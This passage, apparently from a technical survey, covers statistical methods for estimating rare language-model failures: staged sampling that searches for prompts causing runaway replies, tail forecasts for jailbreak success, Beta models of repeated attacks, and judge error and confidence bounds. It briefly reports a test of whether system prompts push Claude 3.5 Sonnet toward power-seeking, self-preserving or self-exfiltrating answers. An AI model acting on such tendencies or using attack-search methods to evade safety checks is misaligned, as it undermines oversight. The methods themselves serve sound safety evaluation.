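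Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their main test checked a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide against 500 properties it should satisfy. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of the properties can be violated. Staged sampling found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight. A typical staged run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

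However, the network was tiny, and the method evaluated it 10 million times per stage, because each of the 10,000 samples went through 1,000 small changes. On images of handwritten digits, 250 changes per sample gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Color photographs, which have about four times as many input values, needed more changes. Generating millions of responses per stage with a large language model would be too expensive.

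Webb and colleagues also needed a stopping rule, because the thresholds keep rising indefinitely if no failure exists. Their version stops when the running estimate falls below a chosen floor and returns an estimate of zero.

### Runaway replies from language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. RARETRAP, the method that Eshra and colleagues used for the runaway replies described earlier, therefore searches the 200 random numbers behind each prompt. A map fixed in advance turns these numbers into a point for each of the prompt's 40 positions, using a different random rotation for each, and the fragment nearest to the point fills the position. A slight change to the numbers moves each point slightly and changes a fragment only when another one becomes nearer, so prompts have neighbors.

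To make a new prompt, RARETRAP adds a small random amount to each number $z$, giving $z'$. It accepts each change with probability $\min(1, e^{(z^2 - z'^2)/2})$, so the numbers still follow a standard normal distribution. It then sends the resulting prompt to the model and keeps it if the reply reaches the current threshold.

RARETRAP begins with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them reach the target, it reports their share and stops. Otherwise it extends the first stage to 1,000 prompts. Each later stage keeps the worst 100 and generates 900 new ones, in 100 chains of nine. With $m$ stages in total, $N = 1{,}000$ prompts per stage, $p_0 = 0.1$ and $n_F$ prompts that reach the target in the last stage, the estimate is

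$$\hat p = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}.$$

These are some of the estimated probabilities that a reply reaches 20,000 fragments, all with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B:

| Model | Estimate | Responses used | Thresholds, in fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 200 | 20,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 | 7,070, then 20,000 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 1.3% | 1,900 | 3,706, then 20,000 |
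| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 | 330, 562, then 20,000 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 | 2,035, 3,652, then 20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.0335% | 3,700 | 878, 1,719, 8,118, then 20,000 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 335 of the last 1,000 replies reached the target. Each of the three earlier thresholds contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimated failure probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.335 = 3.35 \times 10^{-4}$. This estimate is for the model and the provider's safety filter together, because the filter blocked 73% of the prompts drawn at the start. If blocked prompts never count as failures, the probability among prompts that pass the filter is about 0.12%.

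Eshra and colleagues also measured severe repetition. To score a reply, they divide the number of distinct two-fragment sequences by the total number of two-fragment sequences, do the same for three- and four-fragment sequences, and subtract the product of the three results from one. The rarest result was a score of at least 0.99 from Qwen3-14B, produced by 0.041% of prompts built from the model's own fragments. As discussed earlier, such figures can change greatly with the source of the fragments. Of the 40 evaluations of open models, 16 ended after the first 200 prompts.

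The last stage also produces examples of the failure. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used all the available tokens, so the user would have received no text. Several open models wrote that the prompt was unreadable and that they should ask for clarification, then kept writing. Developers could use the prompts from these examples to test whether a fix works.

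### How much it saves

If the samples in each stage were independent, the relative variance of each stage's share would be $(1-p)/(Np)$, as in plain sampling. Multiplying independent estimates approximately adds their relative variances. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, each of the three earlier stages contributes $0.9/100 = 0.009$ and the last contributes $0.665/335 = 0.002$. The total is 0.029, so the relative error would be $\sqrt{0.029} = 0.17$. Plain sampling would need $1/(0.000335 \times 0.029)$, or about 103,000 draws, to reach the same relative error. That is 28 times the 3,700 responses RARETRAP used.

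But only the first stage has independent samples. In later stages each prompt is a modified copy of the one before it, so ten prompts in a chain carry less information than ten separate draws. Let $r$ be the correlation between whether one prompt in a chain reaches the next threshold and whether the following prompt does. If the correlation is $r^k$ between prompts $k$ steps apart, the variance of a stage's estimated share grows by a factor of

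$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Big(1-\frac{k}{10}\Big) r^k.$$

Applying this factor to the last three stages gives the following results:

| Correlation $r$ | Variance multiplied by | Relative error of the estimate | Plain draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 103,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 49,000 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.34 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.46 | 14,000 |

Even the bottom row isn't a worst case, because it treats the 100 chains as independent. Several of the prompts that start one stage may come from the same chain in the previous stage.

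The size of the changes affects the correlation. As Zuev explains, very small changes produce near-copies, while large ones often produce prompts that fall below the threshold, so the chain stays where it was. RARETRAP adjusts the size between stages to target an acceptance rate of 30%. At that rate, 630 of the 900 new responses in a stage result only in a repeated prompt.

RARETRAP's published figures suggest that its error is well above what independent samples would give. Any reply that reaches 32,768 fragments also reaches 20,000, so the longer length can't be more likely. Yet the estimates for Qwen3-14B are 0.76% for 32,768 fragments and 0.39% for 20,000. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, they are 1.5% for 100,000 fragments and 0.93% for 20,000. With independent samples, each estimate would have a relative error of 12% to 14%, so gaps this large in the wrong direction would be very unlikely.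 The runs may have used different random maps from numbers to prompts, but then the choice of map is itself a large source of error.

### How well the estimates have been checked

Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each of four configurations, two for length and two for repetition, and compared the results with plain sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals from plain sampling, as did most of the individual runs. This is good evidence against a large bias in those cases. The spread of single runs is less certain, since the true standard deviation could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five runs. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. Checking the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 against plain sampling would take about 9,000 draws to expect even three failures.

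Webb and colleagues note that staged sampling is unbiased if each stage samples perfectly from the edits above its threshold and scores vary continuously. This offers limited reassurance about RARETRAP, which makes only one change per new prompt. Webb and colleagues made up to 1,000 or more, so RARETRAP's samples have much less chance to spread out.

Tied scores violate the other condition. Suppose a judge with five possible scores gives 970 of the first 1,000 edits a 0 and the other 30 a 0.25. The worst 100 then include 70 zeros, so the threshold is 0 and every new edit passes. If the new edits are well mixed, about 30 of them will again score 0.25, but the stage multiplies the estimate by an extra 0.1, making it ten times too low. Webb and colleagues avoid this error by multiplying by the actual share of edits at or above the threshold, which is 1 here, but the stage still makes no progress.

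Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that RARETRAP doesn't correct for ties. When they used 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200 for Qwen3-14B with its own fragments, the length threshold stayed at 275 for two stages in a row. The run reached the target after 5,500 responses, but they report no probability for it.

### When responses vary at random

RARETRAP's theory assumes that each prompt has a fixed response. The open models met this condition because they always chose the most probable token, but the commercial models used their providers' default settings, which choose tokens at random. The algorithm remains valid if each prompt keeps the score of its first response, but it then samples pairs of prompts and responses rather than prompts alone. The 0.0335% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore the chance that a random prompt gets a very long reply on one try, not the share of prompts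 that reliably cause one. Many of the prompts in the last stage might get ordinary replies if sent again.

Randomness in the replies makes the search less efficient, because a neighbor of a bad prompt can get a mild reply by luck. In the extreme case where the prompt makes no difference, every trial would be a fresh draw. By the fourth stage only one trial in 1,000 would pass, so 900 trials would add about one new pair to the sample.

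### Failures without a warning slope

The search also stalls when edits similar to the failing ones get ordinary scores. Suppose one edit in 10,000 fails and similar edits don't score unusually high. The first 1,000 draws include no failing edit 90% of the time. Later stages then concentrate on whichever edits scored a little above average, and move further away from the failures. The running estimate falls tenfold with each stage, so the evaluator may conclude that the model is extremely safe.

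RARETRAP's results test this only weakly. The thresholds for Qwen3-14B jumped from 562 fragments to 20,000, so the search had almost no gradual increase to follow. But at a failure probability of 0.39%, the first 1,000 prompts would contain about four runaway replies on average, and the later stages could start from those. Only four of the 43 main estimates, including two for Claude Sonnet 4.6, are below one in 1,000, where the search would usually have to find failures that the first stage missed.

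The evidence is more direct for responses than for prompts. Yang and colleagues tested a sampler that makes local changes to a model's output and found that it never reached isolated events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They use a reweighting method instead.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to construct a graded measure of closeness to failure where none existed, using the small models and rare next tokens that Wu and Hilton had studied. They searched over the model's continuous final internal states and scored each state by how far the target token was from being the model's top choice. The estimates were less biased than those from Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but their errors varied more between targets. The method draws internal states from a fitted distribution that only approximates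 the states real text produces, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to this mismatch.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score from known failures. On slightly altered images of handwritten digits, their method estimated the true error rate of 0.40% almost exactly. A standard version of staged sampling gave 0.96%, an overestimate they attribute to a badly set threshold.

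Wang and colleagues also applied the method to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using the judge's internal state to score each response. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers made successes rare by assuming that only a small share of users are attackers. The test therefore doesn't show that a learned score can help reach failures that are rare among the attacks themselves. Learning a score also requires examples of the failure, so it may miss new kinds of failure.

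### From random strings to edits of a request

RARETRAP's prompts are unreadable strings, so its estimates don't directly measure how a model handles different wordings of a real request. The algorithm could still be applied to edits if the evaluator builds them from separate choices. For the 20-word request, each word's wording is one choice, and the evaluator could add others for typos, punctuation and layout. The evaluator then knows the probability of each edit, and two edits are neighbors if they differ in one choice.

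Paraphrases written by a model fit this method less well. An evaluator could ask a model to reword the current paraphrase slightly, but usually wouldn't know how likely that rewording was compared with the reverse change. Without those probabilities, the chain would drift towards wordings the paraphrasing model tends to produce, and the product of the stage probabilities would no longer estimate a probability under the chosen edit distribution.

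## Predicting cases worse than any in the sample

Importance sampling and staged sampling must produce failures to measure them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous. The alternative is to run an ordinary evaluation and extrapolate from its worst results.

### From one input to many

Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of inputs that score $\tau$ or less. One random input stays within $\tau$ with probability $F(\tau)$, and $n$ independent inputs all do so with probability $F(\tau)^n$. The chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is therefore

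$$P\Big(\max_{i \le n} S_i > \tau\Big) = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one edit in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance of at least one exceedance among 1,000 inputs is 63%. The formula is very sensitive to small errors in $F$. If none of 300 sampled edits exceeds the threshold, the sample estimate is $F = 1$, which gives a forecast of zero risk for any number of inputs. But the true rate could still be 1%, which would make an exceedance among 10,000 inputs practically certain.

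The inputs also have to be independent draws from the distribution that the evaluator sampled. If 1,000 uses come from ten companies that each send one fixed wording 100 times, they count as only ten draws. The chance that at least one wording is bad is then 1% instead of 63%, but a bad wording would be used 100 times.

Angell and colleagues tested this formula using the rewordings from their experiment, 25 for each of 309 requests. They pooled all 7,725 and randomly assigned 30% to a fitting set and 70% to a test set. For each threshold, they set $F$ to the share of rewordings in the fitting set whose estimated harm probability was at or below that threshold. The resulting forecasts matched the test set well.

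The paper describes no step to keep all rewordings of a request on the same side of the split between training and test sets. If each rewording was assigned at random, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request landed in the test set is $0.7^{25}$, or about one in 7,500, so almost every request must have had rewordings in both sets. The test therefore shows that some wordings of a request help predict the risk from other wordings of the same request. This is useful to an evaluator studying edits of a fixed set of requests, but it provides little evidence about new requests. Testing prediction on new requests would require assigning each request, with all its rewordings, to a single set.

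The extrapolation was also short, because the test set was only 2.3 times as large as the fitting set. Since $F$ came directly from the observed shares, the method forecasts zero risk for any threshold above the worst value in the fitting set.

### Extreme value theory

To go beyond the worst observed score, the evaluator has to assume something about how the tail continues. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies this. When exceedances are rare, $F(x)^n$ is close to $\exp(-n(1-F(x)))$, so the distribution of the maximum depends only on the upper tail. If that tail is exponential, with $1-F(x) = e^{-x}$, then

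$$F(x)^n \approx \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\ln n)}\big).$$

This is called a Gumbel distribution. Increasing the number of inputs $n$ shifts it to the right by $\ln n$ but doesn't change its shape. Under broad conditions, the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of three types. The other two are the Fréchet, for tails that fall more slowly, like a power of $x$, and the Weibull, for certain tails that end at a finite score.

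The same three cases describe the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold $u$. These follow approximately a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ is the shape parameter. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means that scores stop at $u + \sigma/|\xi|$. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If a share $\zeta$ of inputs exceeds $u$, the score that one input in $n$ exceeds is

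$$Q(n) = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\big((n\zeta)^{\xi} - 1\big),$$

or $u + \sigma\ln(n\zeta)$ when $\xi = 0$.

Small changes in $\xi$ greatly change long extrapolations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scores exceed $u$, that $\sigma = 1$, and that the evaluator wants to estimate the score exceeded with probability one in a million. That score is 4.4 above $u$ if $\xi = -0.2$, 10.8 above if $\xi = 0$ and 38.5 above if $\xi = 0.2$. The standard error of the usual estimate of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)$ divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, or about 0.14 here. Fifty exceedances therefore can't reliably distinguish these three values, and the other 950 scores contain no direct information about the shape of the tail.

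Lowering the threshold gives more exceedances, but the formula is only accurate far into the tail, so milder scores can distort the fit. The usual check is to refit at nearby thresholds and see whether the estimate of $\xi$ stays about the same. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, requires the estimate to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down.

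Zhou measured the toxicity of text from four small open models to find out whether differences that don't show up in averages show up in tail shape. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise $\xi$ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so the apparent effect was about one standard error. The pilot's results had nevertheless passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 exceedances per condition, or about 31,000 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile.

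### Forecasts from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating $\xi$ by assuming that it is zero on a suitable scale. Their method has five steps:

1. For each of $m$ queries, find the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response shows the behavior in question.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Rank the scores, and treat the $i$th highest as the score that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all queries exceeds.
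4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score, using only the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ and convert the score there back to a probability.

Suppose the line passes through −2.6 at one query in 100 and −2.2 at one in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about one in 700,000 and one in 8,300. The line reaches −1.4 at one query in 100,000, so the method predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed about once in 58 tries (1.7%). Yet a test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

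The theoretical argument for a straight line is that the maxima of many distributions approach the Gumbel shape. The other argument is an analogy with training, in which a language model's average error falls as a power of the computing used; Jones and colleagues compare trying more queries to doing more optimization. Neither argument proves that the tail is already straight among the ten worst of 1,000 queries, so the method has to be judged mainly by its results.

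Their main tests used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others or, for aggregate risk, up to 500,000, which they reached by drawing queries repeatedly. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

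| Forecast | Average error of the line | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad response, with one response per query | 19-fold | 330-fold |

These factors come from averaging errors on a logarithmic scale. The line is clearly better than the baseline, but a 47-fold error is large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the data to 1,000 queries reduced the average error to between 16-fold and 29-fold. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the line made them 34% of the time, compared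 with 72% for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself, or copying its own weights or important information elsewhere (self-exfiltration). Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the evaluation had made the bad answer the more likely one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method had a smaller advantage in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

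### A fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of specific text rather than the probability of a harmful response. For each substance, the researchers wrote one sentence containing harmful information and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. In the second row of the table, they used the probability of a key word in the sentence, given the words before it. Both calculations need only one pass through the model, whereas estimating a small probability by sampling takes thousands of responses.

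But a model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence is usually far below the probability of harm. The two also needn't rise together from query to query, because a query might make the model more willing to help but less likely to use that phrasing.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to measuring harm. It used 10,000 queries per setting, with 100 to 500 sampled responses each, and counted a response as useful if it contained the key word anywhere, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also count. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for reporting the highest probability in the evaluation. This is encouraging, but the probabilities were much larger than in the main tests, and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries.

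Sampling also causes problems for the fitted line. With 100 responses per query, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1%, and a query with no bad responses has no finite score. The ten highest estimates also tend to be too high, for the same reason that noise inflates a tail mean. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates instead, which can be far smaller than 1% and measure harm in any wording.

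### Why the line can miss

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores is accurate only to within about a third. In the example with 1,000 queries, an error of that size would move the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 1.7% to either 0.5% or 4.5%. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this noise matters. When they averaged the forecasts from many evaluation sets, the error in the second row of the table fell from 6-fold to 2.4-fold.

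Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish this noise from two other sources of error. One is curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The other is a rare, high-risk kind of input missing from the evaluation, which makes the forecast too low. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, because the highest scores in a sample are on average slightly rarer than step 3 assumes. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

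On more natural inputs, the errors were in the opposite direction. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the worst results among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. This forecast extrapolated much less far than most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts did.

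The proposed remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. A developer could do this, but an outside evaluator has to work with the model's existing tail.

### Retrying the same edit

A different kind of extrapolation asks what happens if people send the same edit many times. Let $\theta$ be an edit's failure rate, and suppose that it varies between edits according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. If every use draws a new edit, only the mean matters, because each use fails with that probability. If people retry the same edit $k$ times, it never fails with probability $(1-\theta)^k$. Averaging this over edits gives

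$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b+k-1}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\,d\theta} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $k$, the share of edits that have never failed falls as $k^{-a}$, and $a$ is the parameter that controls the density near zero. When $a$ is below 1, many edits have failure rates close to zero and hold out for a long time.

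In each column below, the average failure rate is 1%:

| Tries per edit | Never failed, $a = 0.5$, $b = 49.5$ | Never failed, $a = 2$, $b = 198$ | Never failed, every edit at exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 57% | 44% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 2.7% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 0.04% | practically none |

The first two columns look similar after 100 tries but differ by a factor of almost 200 after 10,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, the share falls as $k^{-a}$ exactly when the density near zero behaves like $\theta^{a-1}$, so the rest of the distribution hardly matters. This explains an exception in earlier data on attacks, where the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B had never answered fell faster than any power of $k$. The model had answered every request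 within the number of tries allowed, so no request had a failure rate very close to zero.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used a Beta distribution to predict how many problems a model solves in repeated attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the idea to 159 harmful requests, with an automated attacker making each attempt. They estimate $a$ from the number of successes per request. To predict the share of requests that will have no success after $N$ attempts, they multiply the share with no success after $n$ attempts by $(n/N)^a$. If 30% of requests have no success after 100 attempts and $a = 0.5$, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is $30\% \times 0.1^{0.5}$, or 9.5%.

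Across 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge, their predictions for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact was off by 12 points, because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one. This is good evidence that the Beta model works for a tenfold extrapolation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also reports better predictions from a Beta model than from a straight line fitted to the overall success rate on logarithmic scales. The straight line sometimes predicted rates above 100%.

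A Beta model is much less suitable for predicting the worst edit, because that prediction depends on the density near one. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 49.5$, the model implies that fewer than one edit in a quadrillion fails more than half the time. That figure comes entirely from the assumed formula, and no realistic sample could check it.

### When extrapolation fails

The most serious danger is a second kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain. If one edit in 5,000 triggers it, a sample of 1,000 edits will miss it 82% of the time, but 100,000 edits will trigger it about 20 times. The sampled scores may still fit a straight line perfectly, because they all come from the first kind of failure. As Schwarzer and Niekum note, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores if the common ones carry little information about them.

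Eshra and colleagues' runaway replies show how extrapolation can fail. For Qwen3-14B, extending the trend from the first two thresholds on a logarithmic scale predicts that the longest 0.39% of replies would start at around 700 fragments. They actually reached 20,000, because a model that falls into a loop behaves differently from one that is merely wordy.

A second failure mode can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Kazdan and colleagues model the share of unsolved problems as the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly. A fit to the first few attempts captures only the large term and misses the few hard problems that make up most of the unsolved share later. If the attempts are attacks, these hard problems are requests the model almost always refuses.

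Scores with an upper limit cause a different problem. Zhou's toxicity classifier returned probabilities between 0 and 1. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the fitted $\xi$ was between 0.9 and 1.2 for all four models, which can't be right because it implies a heavy tail with no upper limit. For one model, moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate to −1.01, because many scores were clustered just below 1. Converting each score $s$ to $\ln(s/(1-s))$ removed the limit, and the estimates at the 99th percentile were then between −0.18 and 0. Jones and colleagues' transformation serves the same purpose. No transformation helps with a judge that has five possible scores, since no score is higher than the top one. The evaluator can only estimate how often the top score occurs.

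Usage can also come to differ from the test distribution. If failing edits become 200 times as common, as in the earlier example, the chance of meeting at least one in 10,000 uses rises from 1% to 86%. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters describe only the requests and attack method they used, so a change in either could invalidate the extrapolation.

People who are trying to cause a failure learn from each attempt. They can keep whatever brought the model closer to complying, and others can copy a wording that works. Their attempts are therefore neither independent nor from a fixed distribution, and both Jones and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues exclude them. By the last stage of Eshra and colleagues' search, runaway replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about a thousand times as common as with random prompts. A forecast of the worst of 10,000 random edits may therefore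 greatly underestimate the worst result of 10,000 deliberate attempts.

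## Checking an estimate and stating a bound

An estimate of a rare failure's probability can be badly wrong even when its standard error is small. The proposal distribution may rarely or never sample one kind of failure, a Markov chain may get stuck, or a fitted line may miss a bend in the tail. An evaluator therefore has to test the method without relying on that standard error. Each of the checks below can catch errors that the ones before it miss.

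### Checks on the method

The first check on a staged estimate is at a level where plain sampling still works. For example, staged sampling might give a 2% chance of a score of at least 0.5 and a 0.01% chance of at least 0.9. Checking the second figure directly would take far too many draws, but if the first is right, 2,000 ordinary draws should contain about 40 scores of at least 0.5. If they contain exactly 40, the 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 2.7%, so a staged estimate of 5% would clearly be wrong. Agreement at 0.5 is weaker evidence for the 0.01% figure, because the highest scores may have a different cause from the moderate ones.

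The next check is to repeat the whole procedure, including any tuning, with new random draws. If the runs reuse a tuned proposal, they will tend to miss the same failures. When the runs disagree, the average of their estimates should include the outliers. In the importance-sampling example with a neglected failure, the few runs that found the failure gave estimates that were far too high, but without them the average is too low. Ten runs would include at least one such run 61% of the time.

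Repeating the estimate can't reveal a failure that every run misses, so the evaluator should also plant failures and check whether the method finds them. For the 20-word request with four equally likely wordings per word, a small program could replace the model's reply with a stock harmful one whenever seven chosen words have particular wordings. That happens for one edit in $4^7$, or 0.006%, so the estimate should rise by about 0.006 percentage points. If the method detects all of 20 such planted failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of failures like them. Some planted failures should have high-scoring neighbors and others none, since staged sampling will find the first kind much more easily.

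The last check is to read the flagged responses, because all the others take the judge's word for what counts as a failure.

### The floor set by the judge

Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the judge flags and $f$ the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

of all responses. With $p = 0.01\%$, $f = 0.1\%$ and a judge that misses nothing, 100,000 responses contain 10 real failures and about 100 false alarms. About nine in ten flagged responses are false alarms, and the measured rate is 11 times too high. A model that never failed would still appear to fail 0.1% of the time, however many responses the evaluator collected.

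Subtracting the judge's false-positive rate $f$ rarely helps at such low rates. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 responses known to be harmless, the 95% interval for $f$ is 0.05% to 0.18%, which is much wider than the 0.01% rate being estimated. Reading all 110 flagged responses works better and takes a person a few hours.

Missed failures are harder to find. If a person reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and finds nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of all unflagged responses could still be harmful, which is 30 times the true failure rate in this example. The evaluator can estimate $s$ by mixing known harmful responses into the judge's queue, but only for the kinds of harm they thought to include.

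False alarms can distort the estimate more in a weighted sample. In the example with ten suspect edits and 1,900 draws, a failure on a suspect edit adds about a millionth to the estimate, but a false alarm on any other edit adds 0.00105, about ten times the true rate of 0.0001. The evaluator should therefore start with the flagged responses that have the largest weights when reading them for errors. Staged sampling has a related problem, because it searches for high scores and so also finds responses that the judge wrongly scores high.

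### Estimates, bounds and guarantees

Evaluators make three kinds of claim about the tail that are easy to confuse. "About 0.2% of edits fail" is an estimate. "At most 0.3% fail, with 95% confidence" is a confidence bound, produced by a procedure whose bounds are true in at least 95% of repetitions. "No edit in this set fails" is a guarantee for every edit. The bound is much weaker than the guarantee. If the $4^{20}$ versions of the 20-word request are equally likely, a failure rate of 0.3% means that 3.3 billion of them fail.

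An evaluator can test a bounding method by applying it to cases with known answers and counting its errors. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) does this for rules that decide when a model should withhold an answer. The permitted chance of a false certificate was 20%, and 3 of 89 certificates were false. That is well within the allowance, but many of the certificates share models and data, so they amount to fewer than 89 independent tests.

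### Bounding a tail mean

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, give a general way to bound tail quantities. Their aim is to choose a system prompt, and their method has four steps:

1. Draw validation queries independently from the distribution that the model will face, and score the model's responses under each candidate system prompt.
2. For each candidate, compute a curve that lies above the true quantile at every level at once, with high probability.
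3. Average the curve over the levels of interest. Averaging over the worst $\alpha$ bounds the tail mean, and a single level bounds a quantile.
4. Keep the candidates whose bound is below the chosen limit.

The guarantee covers all the surviving candidates together, so a developer can use the same data to pick the most helpful one. To apply the method to edits, the evaluator fixes the system prompt and uses randomly drawn edits as the validation queries.

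In a test with an older chatbot model, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries. They required that 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. On new queries, the prompt with the best average helpfulness failed this requirement, while the prompt their method selected met it. Other experiments bounded an average error rate and a measure of inequality, each from 500 queries. The theory also covers tail means, but none of these experiments bounded one.

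They also show that a bound can fail when the queries change. A bound of 0.00078 on median toxicity, computed from ordinary queries, was too low for a set of deliberately harmful queries, whose median was 0.00083. A corrected bound, computed from about 40,000 scored ordinary queries and 39,000 unscored harmful ones, was high enough, but its value of 0.0154 was almost 19 times the true median.

A bound on the whole curve is wasteful if the evaluator wants only one tail mean. In the minimization formula for the tail mean, any fixed $t$ gives a value that is at least the true tail mean $C$. The evaluator can therefore choose $t$ from a pilot sample and bound an ordinary average. For scores between 0 and 1, let $X = (S-t)_+$, with sample mean $\bar X$ and sample variance $\hat v$. A standard result called the empirical Bernstein inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

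$$C \le t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v \ln 40}{n}} + \frac{7(1-t)\ln 40}{3(n-1)}\right).$$

In the earlier example, the worst 5% started at 0.4 and averaged 0.60. With 10,000 draws and $t = 0.4$, this bound is about 0.64. The bound based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would be about 0.74. A poor choice of $t$ loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, as long as the evaluator fixes $t$ before seeing the main sample.

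### Certificates from random samples

A certificate for a failure rate is usually just a Clopper–Pearson interval for a carefully specified distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for specifying that distribution. An evaluator writes a short program that draws independent prompts, so anyone can rerun the same test or change one part of it. At 95% confidence, the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution. Qwen-VL, which also reads images, gave incorrect or unsafe driving responses at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

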